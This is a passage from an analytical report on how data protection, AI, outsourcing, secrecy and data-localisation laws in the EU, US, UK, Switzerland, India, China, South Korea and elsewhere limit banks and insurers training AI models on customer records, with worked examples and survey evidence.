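In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor replied in a joint opinion that the new definition would itself create uncertainty. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* quotes their view that a definition should say what personal data is, "instead of what it is not". They also opposed letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stop being personal, since that would determine what the law covers. They proposed EDPB guidance instead, which would leave the definition unchanged but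 would not give banks the firm exemption that some businesses want.

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, kept the existing definition but changed their position on the AI training provision. They opposed it in a draft of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the version of 21 May still left it out. On 21 October the governments adopted a negotiating position that restored it.

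That position would allow training on personal data under legitimate interest, even without pseudonymisation, but customers would keep the right to object, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole. It also contains safeguards meant to allow some training on sensitive data, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. This could matter greatly to insurers. Under a working paper from the Council of the EU, the EDPB would set criteria for when pseudonymisation effectively prevents outsiders from identifying people.

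In noyb's *AI*, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls the training provision "digital expropriation", and noyb reads it as making almost any use of personal data for AI lawful. In Rudl's account the provision is less drastic, because the existing article on legal bases would still apply. If that article's balancing test survives in full, a bank would start from a clearer position but would still have to weigh its customers' interests.

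None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can begin negotiations with the Council only after that. According to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026), the Parliament's political camps were still far apart in October 2026. For now, banks and insurers have to apply the GDPR as it stands.

### The AI Act and representative data

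The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud, and systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Pricing models for motor insurance are not on the list.

Developers of high-risk systems must use training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose, and must check them for biases and gaps. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Technical standards that would help firms show compliance are also late,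 and only one, on quality management, had appeared by October.

The AI Act does not let a bank train on whatever data it needs for a representative dataset. The amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) leaves the GDPR in force with narrow exceptions, and the GDPR requires the bank to use no more personal data than necessary.

The two duties can conflict. Suppose a bank has 400,000 borrowers, of whom 2% are over 75 and 1% default. If the older borrowers default at the same rate, 80 of the 8,000 will default. If a model catches 60% of those defaults, the 95% margin of error on that figure is about 11 percentage points. If the bank keeps only a random tenth of its records to protect privacy, it has about eight such defaults, and the margin grows to roughly 34 points, which is too wide to tell whether the model works for older people.

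The bank could instead keep all 8,000 older borrowers and a tenth of the other 392,000. It would then use 47,200 people's records, 12% of the original, without weakening the test for the older group. But older customers would bear more of the privacy risk, and the bank would lose about 3,500 examples of default among everyone else. The EDPB accepts that minimisation can allow a developer to use data that help to avoid bias, provided that the developer states this purpose clearly and cannot achieve it with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.

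Testing for ethnic bias is even harder, since a lender may not know its customers' ethnic origin. A new provision, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, lets developers of high-risk systems use special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It also covers other systems and the organisations that use them, but does not oblige those groups to run such tests. The authorities had asked for tight limits in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. So a bank may use sensitive data to check whether its model treats a minority unfairly, but this provision does not let it use the same data to predict who will default.

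### A bank's default model

A bank might want to use five years of current-account records to predict which personal-loan customers will fall 90 days behind on payments within a year. The records are personal data even if the bank replaces the names with codes, because it keeps the key that links the codes to customers. Legitimate interest is a plausible legal basis for the training, since the bank can state its aim precisely and bad loans harm borrowers as well as lenders.

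The lawyer would question most closely whether all the data is necessary. If the bank uses its own estimates to calculate capital, the capital rules support keeping five years of repayment outcomes, but monthly totals for income, rent and overdrafts might predict default nearly as well as every transaction. The bank could use a small sample to compare a model trained on monthly totals with one trained on every transaction before using the full records. It would also have a stronger case for including borrowers than for including customers who have never asked for credit, because credit assessment is closer to the borrowers' reason for dealing with the bank.

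Next, the bank would remove payments that reveal health, religion or politics, or group them into broader categories. It would tell customers about the training and let them object before it starts. If a customer objects later, the bank would struggle to show compelling grounds for keeping one person's data among hundreds of thousands, so it should expect to leave that person out when it retrains. Whether it must also change the current model depends on the anonymity test. If the bank then uses the model to refuse loans without meaningful human involvement, Article 22 applies, and the AI Act's data duties will apply from December 2027.

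### An insurer's language model

A motor insurer might want to fine-tune a language model on closed injury claims, including doctors' notes, to summarise new ones. Removing names will not make the files anonymous if the account of an unusual accident still identifies the victim. An injured cyclist who was never the insurer's customer would be unlikely to expect it to train a model on their claim.

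The insurer may have a legitimate interest in handling claims faster, but fine-tuning may not be necessary, because the insurer could put each new file in a general model's prompt instead. The prompt would still contain health data, but the insurer would use the data to handle that claim and would leave everyone else's medical history out of the model.

The ban on using health data is the main obstacle. The exception for legal claims may allow an insurer to read a doctor's note to settle that person's claim, but training a model on the note to speed up other people's claims is much harder to defend. The insurer could ask for explicit consent, but it could not make payment depend on that consent, and it would also need to ask the other people in the file. Some countries have exceptions for insurance. Irish law, for instance, allows the use of health data where necessary and proportionate for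 an insurance policy, but it is uncertain whether training would meet that condition.

The safer project would train on policy wording, repair estimates and letters from which the insurer has removed all medical content. If the insurer has a lawful basis for using the notes, low-rank adaptation would make erasure requests easier to honour, since the insurer could retrain or delete only the added weights. Summarising motor claims is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, but using the same model to price health insurance would be.

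### The United States and the United Kingdom

In US federal law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 mainly regulates whom a financial institution shares customer information with. The institution must give customers a privacy notice and, before it shares their non-public information with an unaffiliated company, usually a chance to opt out. The Act does not require a legal basis for each internal use, so a bank that trained the default model above in-house would not have to pass an equivalent of the three-step test.

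The opt-out also has exceptions. A bank can send data to a company that processes them on its behalf if the bank meets notice requirements and the contract limits further use. These exceptions may cover a model company that fine-tunes a private model for the bank. They would be much harder to apply if that company wanted to train its own general product on the records, and customers would then normally need a chance to refuse. US law therefore distinguishes more sharply between training for the bank and training for the supplier than between training and other internal uses.

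States add rules for insurers. Many follow a model regulation from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state regulators, that requires a person's authorisation before an insurer discloses health information, except for ordinary insurance work such as claims handling. Many have also adopted the association's 2023 bulletin on AI, under which insurers should govern their data and test for errors and unfair discrimination. Colorado goes further with a 2021 law that bars insurers from using outside consumer data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. These rules mainly cover disclosure and a model's effects on people, so an insurer that trains a model itself on claims files may face fewer obstacles than it would in the EU.

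The United Kingdom kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU, including the three-step test and the special protection for health data. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a short list of recognised legitimate interests, including crime prevention, that need no balancing test. A bank may therefore find it easier to justify using customer data to train a fraud model than a model that predicts loan defaults, although it must still show that it needs to use the data. The Act also relaxed the limits on automated decisions that do not use special-category data, provided that people can challenge them and obtain human review.

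UK regulators have mostly explained how existing law applies to AI. The Information Commissioner's Office advises organisations to treat developing and using a model as separate purposes and to identify a legal basis for each. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, such as the duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. UK law also lets insurers use health data to administer claims when this serves a substantial public interest. An insurer fine-tuning a model on medical notes would still have to show that the training was necessary to administer claims, and its case would be weaker if a model could summarise claims without that training.

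## Rules on which suppliers and countries may receive the data

A bank with a lawful reason to train a model must still decide where to train it. If it has too few chips of its own, it will want to copy the records to a cloud provider or a model company, and further laws then apply. Outsourcing rules set terms for dealing with suppliers. Secrecy rules can stop the bank from sharing records with outsiders, and location rules can require it to keep them inside a particular country. Courts in a supplier's home country may also be able to demand the records, wherever the supplier stores them.

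### Outsourcing rules in the EU

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and investment firms since January 2025. Under Article 30 (text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman), a contract for computing services must name the regions or countries where the supplier will process and store data, and the supplier must give notice before changing them. The customer must also be able to get its data back in an accessible format if the supplier fails or the contract ends.

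Stricter terms apply if the service supports a critical or important function, meaning one whose disruption would materially harm the firm's finances, services or compliance. The contract must give the bank, its auditors and its supervisor unrestricted rights to inspect the supplier. It must also provide a transition period in which the supplier continues the service while the bank arranges a replacement. A fraud model that blocks live payments would probably support such a function, but a one-off experiment on old card payments probably would not.

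The exit terms are hard to apply to fine-tuning. A cloud provider can easily return a file of payments, but a bank that has fine-tuned a model company's closed model usually cannot run the result anywhere else. OpenAI's customers face this problem as the company winds down its self-serve fine-tuning. A bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model on rented machines can keep the finished model when it leaves the provider.

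DORA also requires every firm to keep a register of its technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that EU supervisors used these registers to find the suppliers on which the financial sector most depends, assessed how easily firms could replace them, and heard the suppliers' objections. The first list of critical suppliers has 19 companies, according to HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports that they include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, but banks can use their models through cloud companies that were on it.

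Supervisors can inspect the designated companies and make recommendations to them. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reports about 30 supervisors for 19 companies, including some of the world's largest. Banks and insurers stay responsible for their own risks, so they cannot treat a supplier's place on the list as approval to use that supplier.

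These rules do not ban the use of the cloud. DORA's preamble rejects strict caps on how much a firm may depend on one supplier, because caps could hinder business and limit freedom of contract. A supplier from outside the EU can serve European banks, but if supervisors designate it as critical, it must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months.

The European Central Bank (ECB) (2025), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, takes a similar position in its guide to cloud outsourcing. The guide, which is not legally binding, first lists the cloud's advantages, including security, lower cost and access to new technology. It then lists what a bank should examine before signing, including the political stability of the country that will hold the data, the risks of sharing machines with other customers, and the difficulty of switching supplier. The bank should also plan for its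 provider cutting off service without warning, by keeping access to the data it would need to continue operating.

A bank's auditors cannot rely only on certificates that the provider supplies, according to Jones Day's *New ECB Guide on Outsourcing Cloud Services to Cloud Service Providers* (2025). The ECB encourages banks to audit providers jointly, which spreads the cost. For a training job, these rules add paperwork, negotiation and some delay, which a large bank can handle more easily than a small one. An established cloud company will already have contracts that meet DORA's terms, but a young AI company may not.

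### Outsourcing rules elsewhere

The United Kingdom also supervises important suppliers directly. Under rules in force since January 2025, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten financial stability. The company must then test its resilience, report serious incidents and answer to the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Banks and insurers must still manage their own contracts. Under the Bank of England's 2021 outsourcing policy, they are expected to assess the risks of each location but do not have to keep data in Britain.

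In the United States, the three main federal banking regulators issued joint, non-binding guidance on third parties in June 2023. It covers supplier relationships from planning and checks through the contract and monitoring to termination, and recommends closer attention to more critical activities. The regulators advise banks to consider contract terms that stop a supplier from using customer information for anything beyond the contracted service. Such a term would write into the contract the distinction that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act already makes between training for the bank and training for the supplier. The guidance does not cover insurers because the states regulate them.

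Japan's Financial Services Agency makes the same distinction in a discussion paper on AI. According to *Financial AI in-house* (Yokota, 2026), a bank that enters customer information into an outside AI service should normally manage the provider as a company entrusted with personal data. The contract with the provider should cover whether it may do additional training that the bank has not ordered.

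### Secrecy in Switzerland

Article 47 of the Swiss Banking Act makes it a crime for a bank's employees or agents to disclose what clients have entrusted to the bank. The maximum penalty is normally three years in prison, and negligence can bring a fine of up to 250,000 francs. The duty also covers corporate clients, so a bank would not avoid it by training only on business accounts.

Training a model inside the bank does not normally disclose anything to outsiders. The law is less clear about cloud providers. A provider's staff may count as the bank's agents and so come under the same duty of secrecy, but Swiss lawyers disagree about how well this works for a provider abroad, where Swiss prosecutors have little power. The Swiss Bankers Association says in its cloud guidelines that a bank can use a provider without asking each client to waive secrecy if technical, organisational and contractual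 measures adequately protect the data. Many banks also include a waiver in their general terms.

Replacing client names with codes and keeping the key in Switzerland helps only if the provider cannot recognise clients from their payment histories. The bank must also consider who will use the finished model, because a model that outputs a client's information to an outsider could breach secrecy long after training has ended.

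### Data that must stay in a country

India has one of the clearest localisation rules. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, ordered payment companies to store all their payment data only in India. The order covers customers' details and the full record of each transaction. For a payment between India and another country, companies can also keep a copy abroad if needed.

In 2019 the Reserve Bank clarified that a company may process a payment abroad if it deletes the foreign copy and brings the data back within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner. This is too short for a large training job. Revolut's largest training run would need at least 448 chips instead of 32 to finish in a day. Even a run that finished in time might not be allowed, because the 24 hours are for processing a payment, and training starts after the payment is complete.

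The Reserve Bank enforced the rule in 2021 by stopping American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new customers in India because they had not complied. It lifted Mastercard's ban almost a year later. A foreign cloud company can still host the training if it uses machines in India and keeps the records there.

China controls exports of personal data through several overlapping laws. A 2011 central bank notice generally requires banks to store, process and analyse personal financial information inside the country. Under rules from March 2024, an organisation needs a government security assessment once it has sent sensitive information, which includes financial account information, about 10,000 people abroad since the start of the year. Data needed to carry out a customer's own cross-border payment are exempt, but a training set would rarely qualify, and 10,000 customers are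 very few for a transaction model. An international bank would therefore normally train its Chinese model in China.

Rules differ among the Gulf states. Saudi Arabia's central bank expects financial firms to use cloud services located in the kingdom and requires its explicit approval for services elsewhere. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires banks to keep their master records in the country and to obtain its non-objection before they outsource important activities. A bank there might therefore get permission to train a model on a second copy held abroad. The financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi have their own data protection laws, which allow transfers with suitable safeguards, so two banks in the same city can face different rules.

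### South Korea's network separation rule

Under South Korea's best-known restriction, banks and insurers have had to keep their internal systems separate from the internet since 2013. They therefore could not use an outside AI service, even one hosted within the country.

A cyberattack that paralysed several banks and broadcasters led to the network separation rule (Park, 2026, *Fighting AI with AI*). The rule required financial firms to keep internet-connected business networks physically apart from the systems that handle customer and transaction data (The Investor). Firms had adopted physical separation by the end of 2014 (Asia Business Daily, *Financial Sector AI Adoption... Authorities Push for Network Separation Regulation Improvement*). It made it harder for an attacker who took over a computer through a malicious email to reach the ledger.

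Network separation also kept out most generative AI services, because they run in a cloud and customers reach them over the internet. A bank could train a model on its own machines or copy an open-weight model onto its internal network, but it could not connect its internal systems to an outside model to ask about a loan file, or upload the file for fine-tuning. The country's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC) (2024), said the rule also hampered research inside the banks. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the FSC was by then blaming network separation for a decline in the financial sector's competitiveness.

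In August 2024 the FSC announced that it would relax the rule in stages. It began with a regulatory sandbox, which exempts approved projects from particular rules. A bank could apply to use an outside generative model if it put extra security in place and let government bodies inspect it. The FSC planned to allow pseudonymised data first and to consider fully identifiable credit information after seeing how the early projects went.

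By April 2026 the FSC had approved 169 generative AI services, but firms had launched only 45 of them, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Financial Service Launches Accelerated* (2026). Some of the others were probably still in development. The approval procedure also caused delays, because a firm that wanted to switch to a newer model had to seek approval again, even if the change carried little security risk. That is a serious handicap when model companies release new versions every few months. Since 15 April, the Financial Security Institute, which advises on security in the sector, has sorted such changes by their effect on security, and firms can make minor ones immediately.

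Five days later the FSC exempted ordinary cloud software from network separation, so firms can use it without sandbox approval. According to the FSC's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026), the exemption covers administrative work but excludes personal identification and credit information. Firms still need sandbox approval to use pseudonymised data in such software. The change therefore helped banks with office work more than with fraud or credit models.

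Concern about AI-assisted hacking then sped up the reform. In May 2026, after discussing the risks from Anthropic's Mythos model, the FSC offered one-year exemptions to firms that wanted to use advanced AI to find weaknesses in their own systems. It limited the exemptions to cyber defence and to 49 firms with at least 10 trillion won in assets and 1,000 staff (FSC, *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector*, 2026). In September the FSC opened the scheme to more non-bank and electronic finance companies (FSC, *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies*, 2026). That raised the number of eligible firms to 75 (방, *망분리 빗장 푸는 금융권…보안 초점, ‘망’넘어 ‘사람’으로*, 2026).

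Park writes that 37 financial companies then reported 40 breaches between 30 September and early November, which exposed more than 473,000 records. Thieves took at least 1 billion won, or roughly $700,000. The network separation rule was still in force, so it does not stop every attack, but nobody can count the attacks it has prevented. Financial firms argue that the rule keeps them from using the best tools against attackers who have AI. Hwang Suk-jin, a security specialist at Dongguk University, told Park that each new outside connection gives hackers another way in. He would vary the degree of separation across systems and data instead of scrapping the rule.

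On 5 November 2026 the FSC's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, announced a task force to plan a phased replacement of the network separation rule by the first quarter of 2027. On 1 December the FSC said it would widen the exceptions and lift the rule for firms with strong security, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). Until those changes take effect, a bank still needs an exemption to connect its internal systems to an outside model.

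Lifting the rule alone would not let Korean banks train models on all the data they hold, because they generally need each customer's prior consent to use personal credit information. In July, the Korean newspaper Financial News (2026) described this consent requirement as one of the main remaining barriers. The FSC now plans to relax the consent rules and allow limited sharing with affiliates and strategic partners. Sharing between affiliates could matter more for fraud models than access to an outside chatbot, since it might let a group combine its bank's records with its card company's.

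### How the US CLOUD Act works

In 2013, US prosecutors served a warrant on Microsoft for emails it stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won in an appeals court in 2016. In March 2018, before the Supreme Court had decided the case, Congress changed the law by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act).

The Act applies to companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that provide communications, data storage or computer processing to the public and are subject to US jurisdiction. A European cloud company with substantial business in the United States may also be covered, so choosing a supplier without a US headquarters reduces exposure to the Act but does not always remove it.

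The order can cover both a customer's files and records about the customer, anywhere in the world, if the provider has "possession, custody, or control" of them. Suppose a German bank keeps training files in a Frankfurt data centre run by an American company's German subsidiary. If the American parent can retrieve the files, it will probably have to produce them. If only the bank holds the encryption keys, the provider may be able to produce only unreadable data, and the Act does not itself require it to decrypt the files. Encryption gives less protection during training, when the provider's machines normally hold a readable copy.

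Investigators using the CLOUD Act normally need a warrant to obtain the contents of files stored in a cloud. A judge must find probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what the investigators are looking for. A warrant for one suspect's payments would therefore be much more plausible than one for the histories of ten million customers. Investigators can get basic account information, such as the bank's contact and billing details, with a subpoena, which requires less evidence.

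Since 2017, the Justice Department's policy has been to ask a business, such as a bank, directly for its data, where practical, before going to its cloud provider. If asking the bank could harm an investigation, prosecutors may go to the provider, and a judge can forbid the provider to tell the bank.

The provider then has 14 days to challenge the order under the Act's own procedure. It must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident and that disclosure would risk breaking the law of a qualifying country. To qualify, a country must have an agreement with the United States under the Act, as the United Kingdom and Australia do. The judge weighs the interests of both countries, the customer's links to the United States, and whether investigators could get the data another way. If the data is in a country without an agreement, the provider can still ask the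 court to consider foreign law under older legal principles, but the outcome is less predictable.

A provider can therefore face conflicting orders. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's demand for personal data can be recognised only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, although other grounds may allow the transfer. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

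American providers reply that the risk is small in practice. They say they examine each demand, challenge those that conflict with local law, and refer investigators to the customer where they can. AWS has said that it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States in response to demands received since 2020, when it began publishing the figure. Providers also note that other governments claim similar powers. Under EU rules on electronic evidence that took effect in August 2026, a court in one member state can order a cloud company serving the EU to produce data, wherever the company stores them.

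Critics answer that a good record is no guarantee. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French approval. He said under oath that he could not, but that it had never happened. The big American providers have since launched sovereign cloud services in Europe. But the lawyer Andrew Joint says in AsiaOne's *European, Asian banks to boost spending on 'data repatriation'* (2026) that there is a "very strong argument" that US-headquartered providers would have to disclose data held abroad in some circumstances.

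The providers and the critics can both be right, because the providers are describing how often disclosure happens and the critics whether the law allows it. Most banks are unlikely to receive an order for their fraud-training data, and any order would probably concern a few suspects. A bank that serves foreign governments or companies under US sanctions has more reason to worry. If such a bank has a New York branch, moving to a European cloud may protect it less than it hopes, because US authorities can demand data from the bank itself.

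### One fraud model for Germany, India and Singapore

A hypothetical German bank has subsidiaries in India and Singapore. Each year it confirms 5,000 cases of payment fraud in Germany, 3,000 in India and 400 in Singapore. Its data scientists want to train one model on all 8,400 cases, along with millions of ordinary payments. In this example, each subsidiary has a lawful basis for the training itself.

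The German records can stay in Frankfurt, but moving them outside the European Economic Area, or letting an analyst in Mumbai view them remotely, counts as a transfer under the GDPR. The European Commission has not recognised India's or Singapore's data protection as adequate, so the bank would normally need to use the Commission's standard contractual clauses. It would also have to check whether local law, such as government powers to demand data, would undermine the promises in those clauses.

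Singapore does not require its bank to keep the records in the country. Its Banking Act protects customer information, with exceptions that include one for operations a bank outsources. Singapore's privacy law also requires data sent abroad to have protection comparable to what that law provides. India requires payment records to stay in India, except for copies of cross-border payment records that the bank needs abroad.

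| Records | Train in Frankfurt | Train in Mumbai | Train in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| German payments | Yes | With GDPR transfer safeguards | With GDPR transfer safeguards |
| Indian domestic payments | No | Yes | No |
| Singaporean payments | With a secrecy exception and comparable protection | With a secrecy exception and comparable protection | Yes |

India has the strictest rule on exports, and Mumbai is the only one of the three cities where the bank could hold all the records together. But the bank would have to send millions of German payment histories there, and it might struggle to show that this was necessary when it could train most of the model in Frankfurt.

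A more practical plan is to combine the German and Singaporean records in Frankfurt, which gives the first model 5,400 fraud cases. Singapore gains most, since it had only 400 of its own. The bank then sends a copy of the trained model, but not the records, to Mumbai and fine-tunes it on India's 3,000 cases. If the first model retains personal data from Germany, sending the model to India also counts as a transfer of that data and needs the same safeguards as sending the records.

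The Indian copy benefits from all three countries' cases, but the Frankfurt model is not trained on Indian cases, so the bank might want to bring the Indian copy's parameters back to Frankfurt. It is unclear whether the Reserve Bank's order, which was written for payment data, also covers a model trained on that data. The bank should therefore ask the Reserve Bank first, particularly if tests show that the model can reproduce transactions. Meanwhile, fraud analysts in Mumbai could describe a new scheme to their colleagues without sending any customer's records. Federated learning is a more systematic way to share what the models learn.

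The bank could rent machines for both stages from the same American provider, using its data centres in Frankfurt and Mumbai. That would satisfy India's storage rule, and DORA would allow it with the right contract. But a US court could then order the provider to produce both sets of records.

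## Why institutions hold data back: surveys, incidents and costs

Many banks could lawfully train a model on rented cloud servers but choose not to. A privacy lawyer may object, a manager may fear a leak, or an engineer may be unable to get usable records out of a thirty-year-old system. Outsiders rarely learn which reason applies. Several large surveys give a rough idea of how common each reason is, but most of their questions are about AI in general rather than training on customer records.

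### The Cambridge survey

The widest survey comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Between October 2025 and January 2026, it questioned 628 organisations operating in 151 jurisdictions: 203 young financial-technology firms (fintechs), 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 companies that sell AI to the sector and 130 regulators. Financial firms most often named data privacy as a top risk (74%), followed by false or unreliable answers from models (70%). Among regulators, 80% named privacy.

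Many firms use outside models despite these worries. Some 76% of the financial firms use OpenAI's models, and 74% named privacy as a top risk. If the same firms answered both questions, at least half of them did both (74 + 76 − 100 = 50). They may be giving the models computer code and public documents but not customer records.

The survey is less reliable for the biggest banks, which hold the most records, because only 49 of the 352 financial firms had more than 5,000 employees. Participation was also voluntary, and the Centre warns that firms more interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

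### Old systems and incomplete records

The AI vendors in the survey most often cited poor or incomplete data as a problem at their clients (72%), followed by old or disconnected systems (46%) and restrictions on sharing data (41%). Some 49% of traditional institutions and 34% of fintechs also named the availability and quality of data as an obstacle, so the complaint does not come only from vendors, who may prefer to blame a client's data for a disappointing product. Data availability and quality was already one of the top two barriers in the Centre's 2020 survey.

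Suppose a bank keeps current accounts, cards and mortgages in three systems, each with its own customer numbers. Before it can train a model on complete histories, it has to match customers across the systems, fill gaps in the records and find out what old codes mean. Lifting every legal restriction would not shorten that work. Poor records also make the legal work harder, because the bank cannot remove payments that reveal health or religion until it knows which fields contain them.

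Firms' ages may also explain much of the difference in where they do their computing. Many of the traditional institutions that rely on their own premises or local clouds probably paid for data centres long before public clouds became common, whereas a typical fintech started in the cloud. The reported gap is 16 percentage points, but if all 149 institutions and 203 fintechs answered, random error alone means the true gap could be anywhere from 6 to 26 points.

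In its summary of three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, the Bank of England (2026) noted that some insurers have little data on individual customers because they hear from them only at renewal or after a loss. These insurers have no daily customer history like a bank's, so looser privacy rules would not make one available.

### How much comes from the law

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) provides the most direct evidence on the law. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 118 firms, which rated each constraint on their use of AI as large, medium or small.

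| Constraint | Large | Medium | Small | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection and privacy rules | 23% | 29% | 10% | 62% |
| Resilience and cyber security rules | 12% | 22% | 17% | 51% |
| FCA rules on consumers and conduct | 5% | 21% | 23% | 49% |
| Shortage of skills | 25% | 32% | 24% | 81% |
| Safety, security and robustness of models | 19% | 32% | 30% | 81% |
| Transparency and explainability | 16% | 38% | 25% | 79% |

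Data protection was the heaviest regulatory constraint on British firms, but more of them had trouble finding skilled people or making models safe and explainable. A third called the data protection rules burdensome. At most 11% can have found them unclear, because the three highest figures for lack of clarity were all for other rules, and the lowest of those was 11%. Their complaint was therefore different from that of the business groups that call the GDPR unpredictable.

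In April 2026, two of the Bank's deputy governors wrote to ministers that many of those consulted saw nothing in the rules to stop British firms from adopting AI safely (Breeden and Woods, 2026). Their letter appears to contradict the results above but adds no new evidence on this point, because it describes responses to a discussion paper from October 2022, when few banks had any experience of generative AI.

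Those respondents may also have been thinking mainly of the financial regulators' own rules. At the 2025 roundtables, participants supported the Bank's rules on AI but called data protection law a challenge. Several said the law slowed their projects by requiring a formal impact assessment for some uses of personal data. Participants also warned that new location rules abroad could stop them from using one system across borders.

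The Bank of England heard at the same meetings that risk staff, who check the work of a firm's business teams, remained cautious about AI and could delay projects. Two possible reasons were a shortage of people who understood the technology and a wish to be able to prove to supervisors that the firm had complied with every expectation. The second reason is partly a legal concern and partly fear, so a survey in which firms must choose between the two will miscount it. Participants disagreed about whether the caution was excessive.

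The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) groups the obstacles to adoption under five themes, including regulatory clarity, skills and reliance on foreign suppliers. Data protection is not one of them. This is only weak evidence that privacy law is a minor problem, because the government wrote the plan to promote AI and describes all the obstacles as manageable.

### Buying AI from outside

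British firms have meanwhile become more dependent on other companies' AI. In 2022, third parties did most of the development or deployment for 17% of the AI systems in the Bank and FCA's survey. The share rose to 33% in 2024 and 39% in October 2026 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Among the systems that firms considered most important, it rose from 35% to 53% in two years. Different firms answered each time. The ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of the 2026 total, so decisions at a few companies could change the overall share substantially.

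Security was the most common reason for hesitating. In the 2026 survey reported in DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), 40% of firms called information security and operational resilience a major constraint on third-party AI, and 34% named limited transparency. In 2024, 23% called data protection a large constraint, but that question was about regulation of all AI, whereas the 2026 question was about outside suppliers. Comparing the 40% with the 23% therefore cannot show whether data protection has become a bigger or smaller obstacle. The 2026 result does suggest that many firms would worry about outside suppliers even if privacy law were looser.

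Many of these firms do little to check whether their fears are justified. Wraight reports that 24% had deep knowledge of the third-party systems they used, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. According to DIGIT, only about half of the firms that completed the full survey tested their AI systems for leaks.

The Bank of Japan surveyed 150 Japanese financial institutions in 2026 and found that 79.3% were using generative AI and another 11.3% were trying it out, Yokota reports. They were more wary of showing its output directly to customers than of using it for internal work such as drafting and transcription. Most considered the technology usable but in need of improvement, according to Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan's financial institutions use GenAI*. This wariness probably reflects concern about wrong answers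 more than about leaks, and moving the model in-house would not make its answers more accurate.

### Plans to bring data home

Some banks plan to move data back out of public clouds. On 1 December 2026, a Reuters story on AsiaOne reported a forecast that large European and Asian banks would increase their spending on this by 51% a year, to an average of $196 million each by 2029. The forecast comes from Everpure, which sells data storage and would profit if banks bought more of it. Everpure estimated the banks' IT budgets at 3 to 5% of their published revenue and polled 371 senior executives about their plans.

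Everpure's published figures are hard to reconcile. It expects the share of IT budgets spent on repatriating data to rise from 8.7% to 13.24%, which would increase spending by 52% in total if budgets stayed the same. The published growth rate of 51% a year would multiply spending by 3.44 over three years, so IT budgets would have to more than double (3.44 / 1.52 = 2.26). The 51% may be the total increase, but Everpure gave no figures for earlier years, so outsiders cannot check. The poll is stronger evidence of executives' wish for more control over customer data than of how much they will spend to get it.

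Sukand Ramachandran of the consultancy BCG told Reuters that banks would probably move selected work gradually and keep their large technology providers, much as BNP Paribas already divides its workloads. He added that banks might struggle to find enough data-centre space, because AI companies want it too. A bank that brings its records home may therefore have nowhere nearby to train a large model on them.

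### Would keeping the data in-house have helped?

The best-known cloud breach at a bank happened at Capital One, which had moved much of its computing to AWS. In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, found a badly configured firewall on one of the bank's systems. She made it pass her request to an internal AWS service that issues temporary credentials. Those credentials gave access to far more storage than the firewall needed, and she copied records on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada, mostly from credit card applications. Capital One had encrypted the data, but her access also let her decrypt it.

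Keeping the records in-house would have closed that route, because the credential service is part of the cloud. But a bank can also misconfigure a firewall or grant overly broad permissions on its own machines. In 2017 the credit bureau Equifax lost records on about 147 million people from systems it ran itself, after it failed to fix a known flaw in its web software. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, fined Capital One $80 million for poor risk management when it moved to the cloud. The regulator did not make the bank move back, and Capital One closed its last data centre in 2020.

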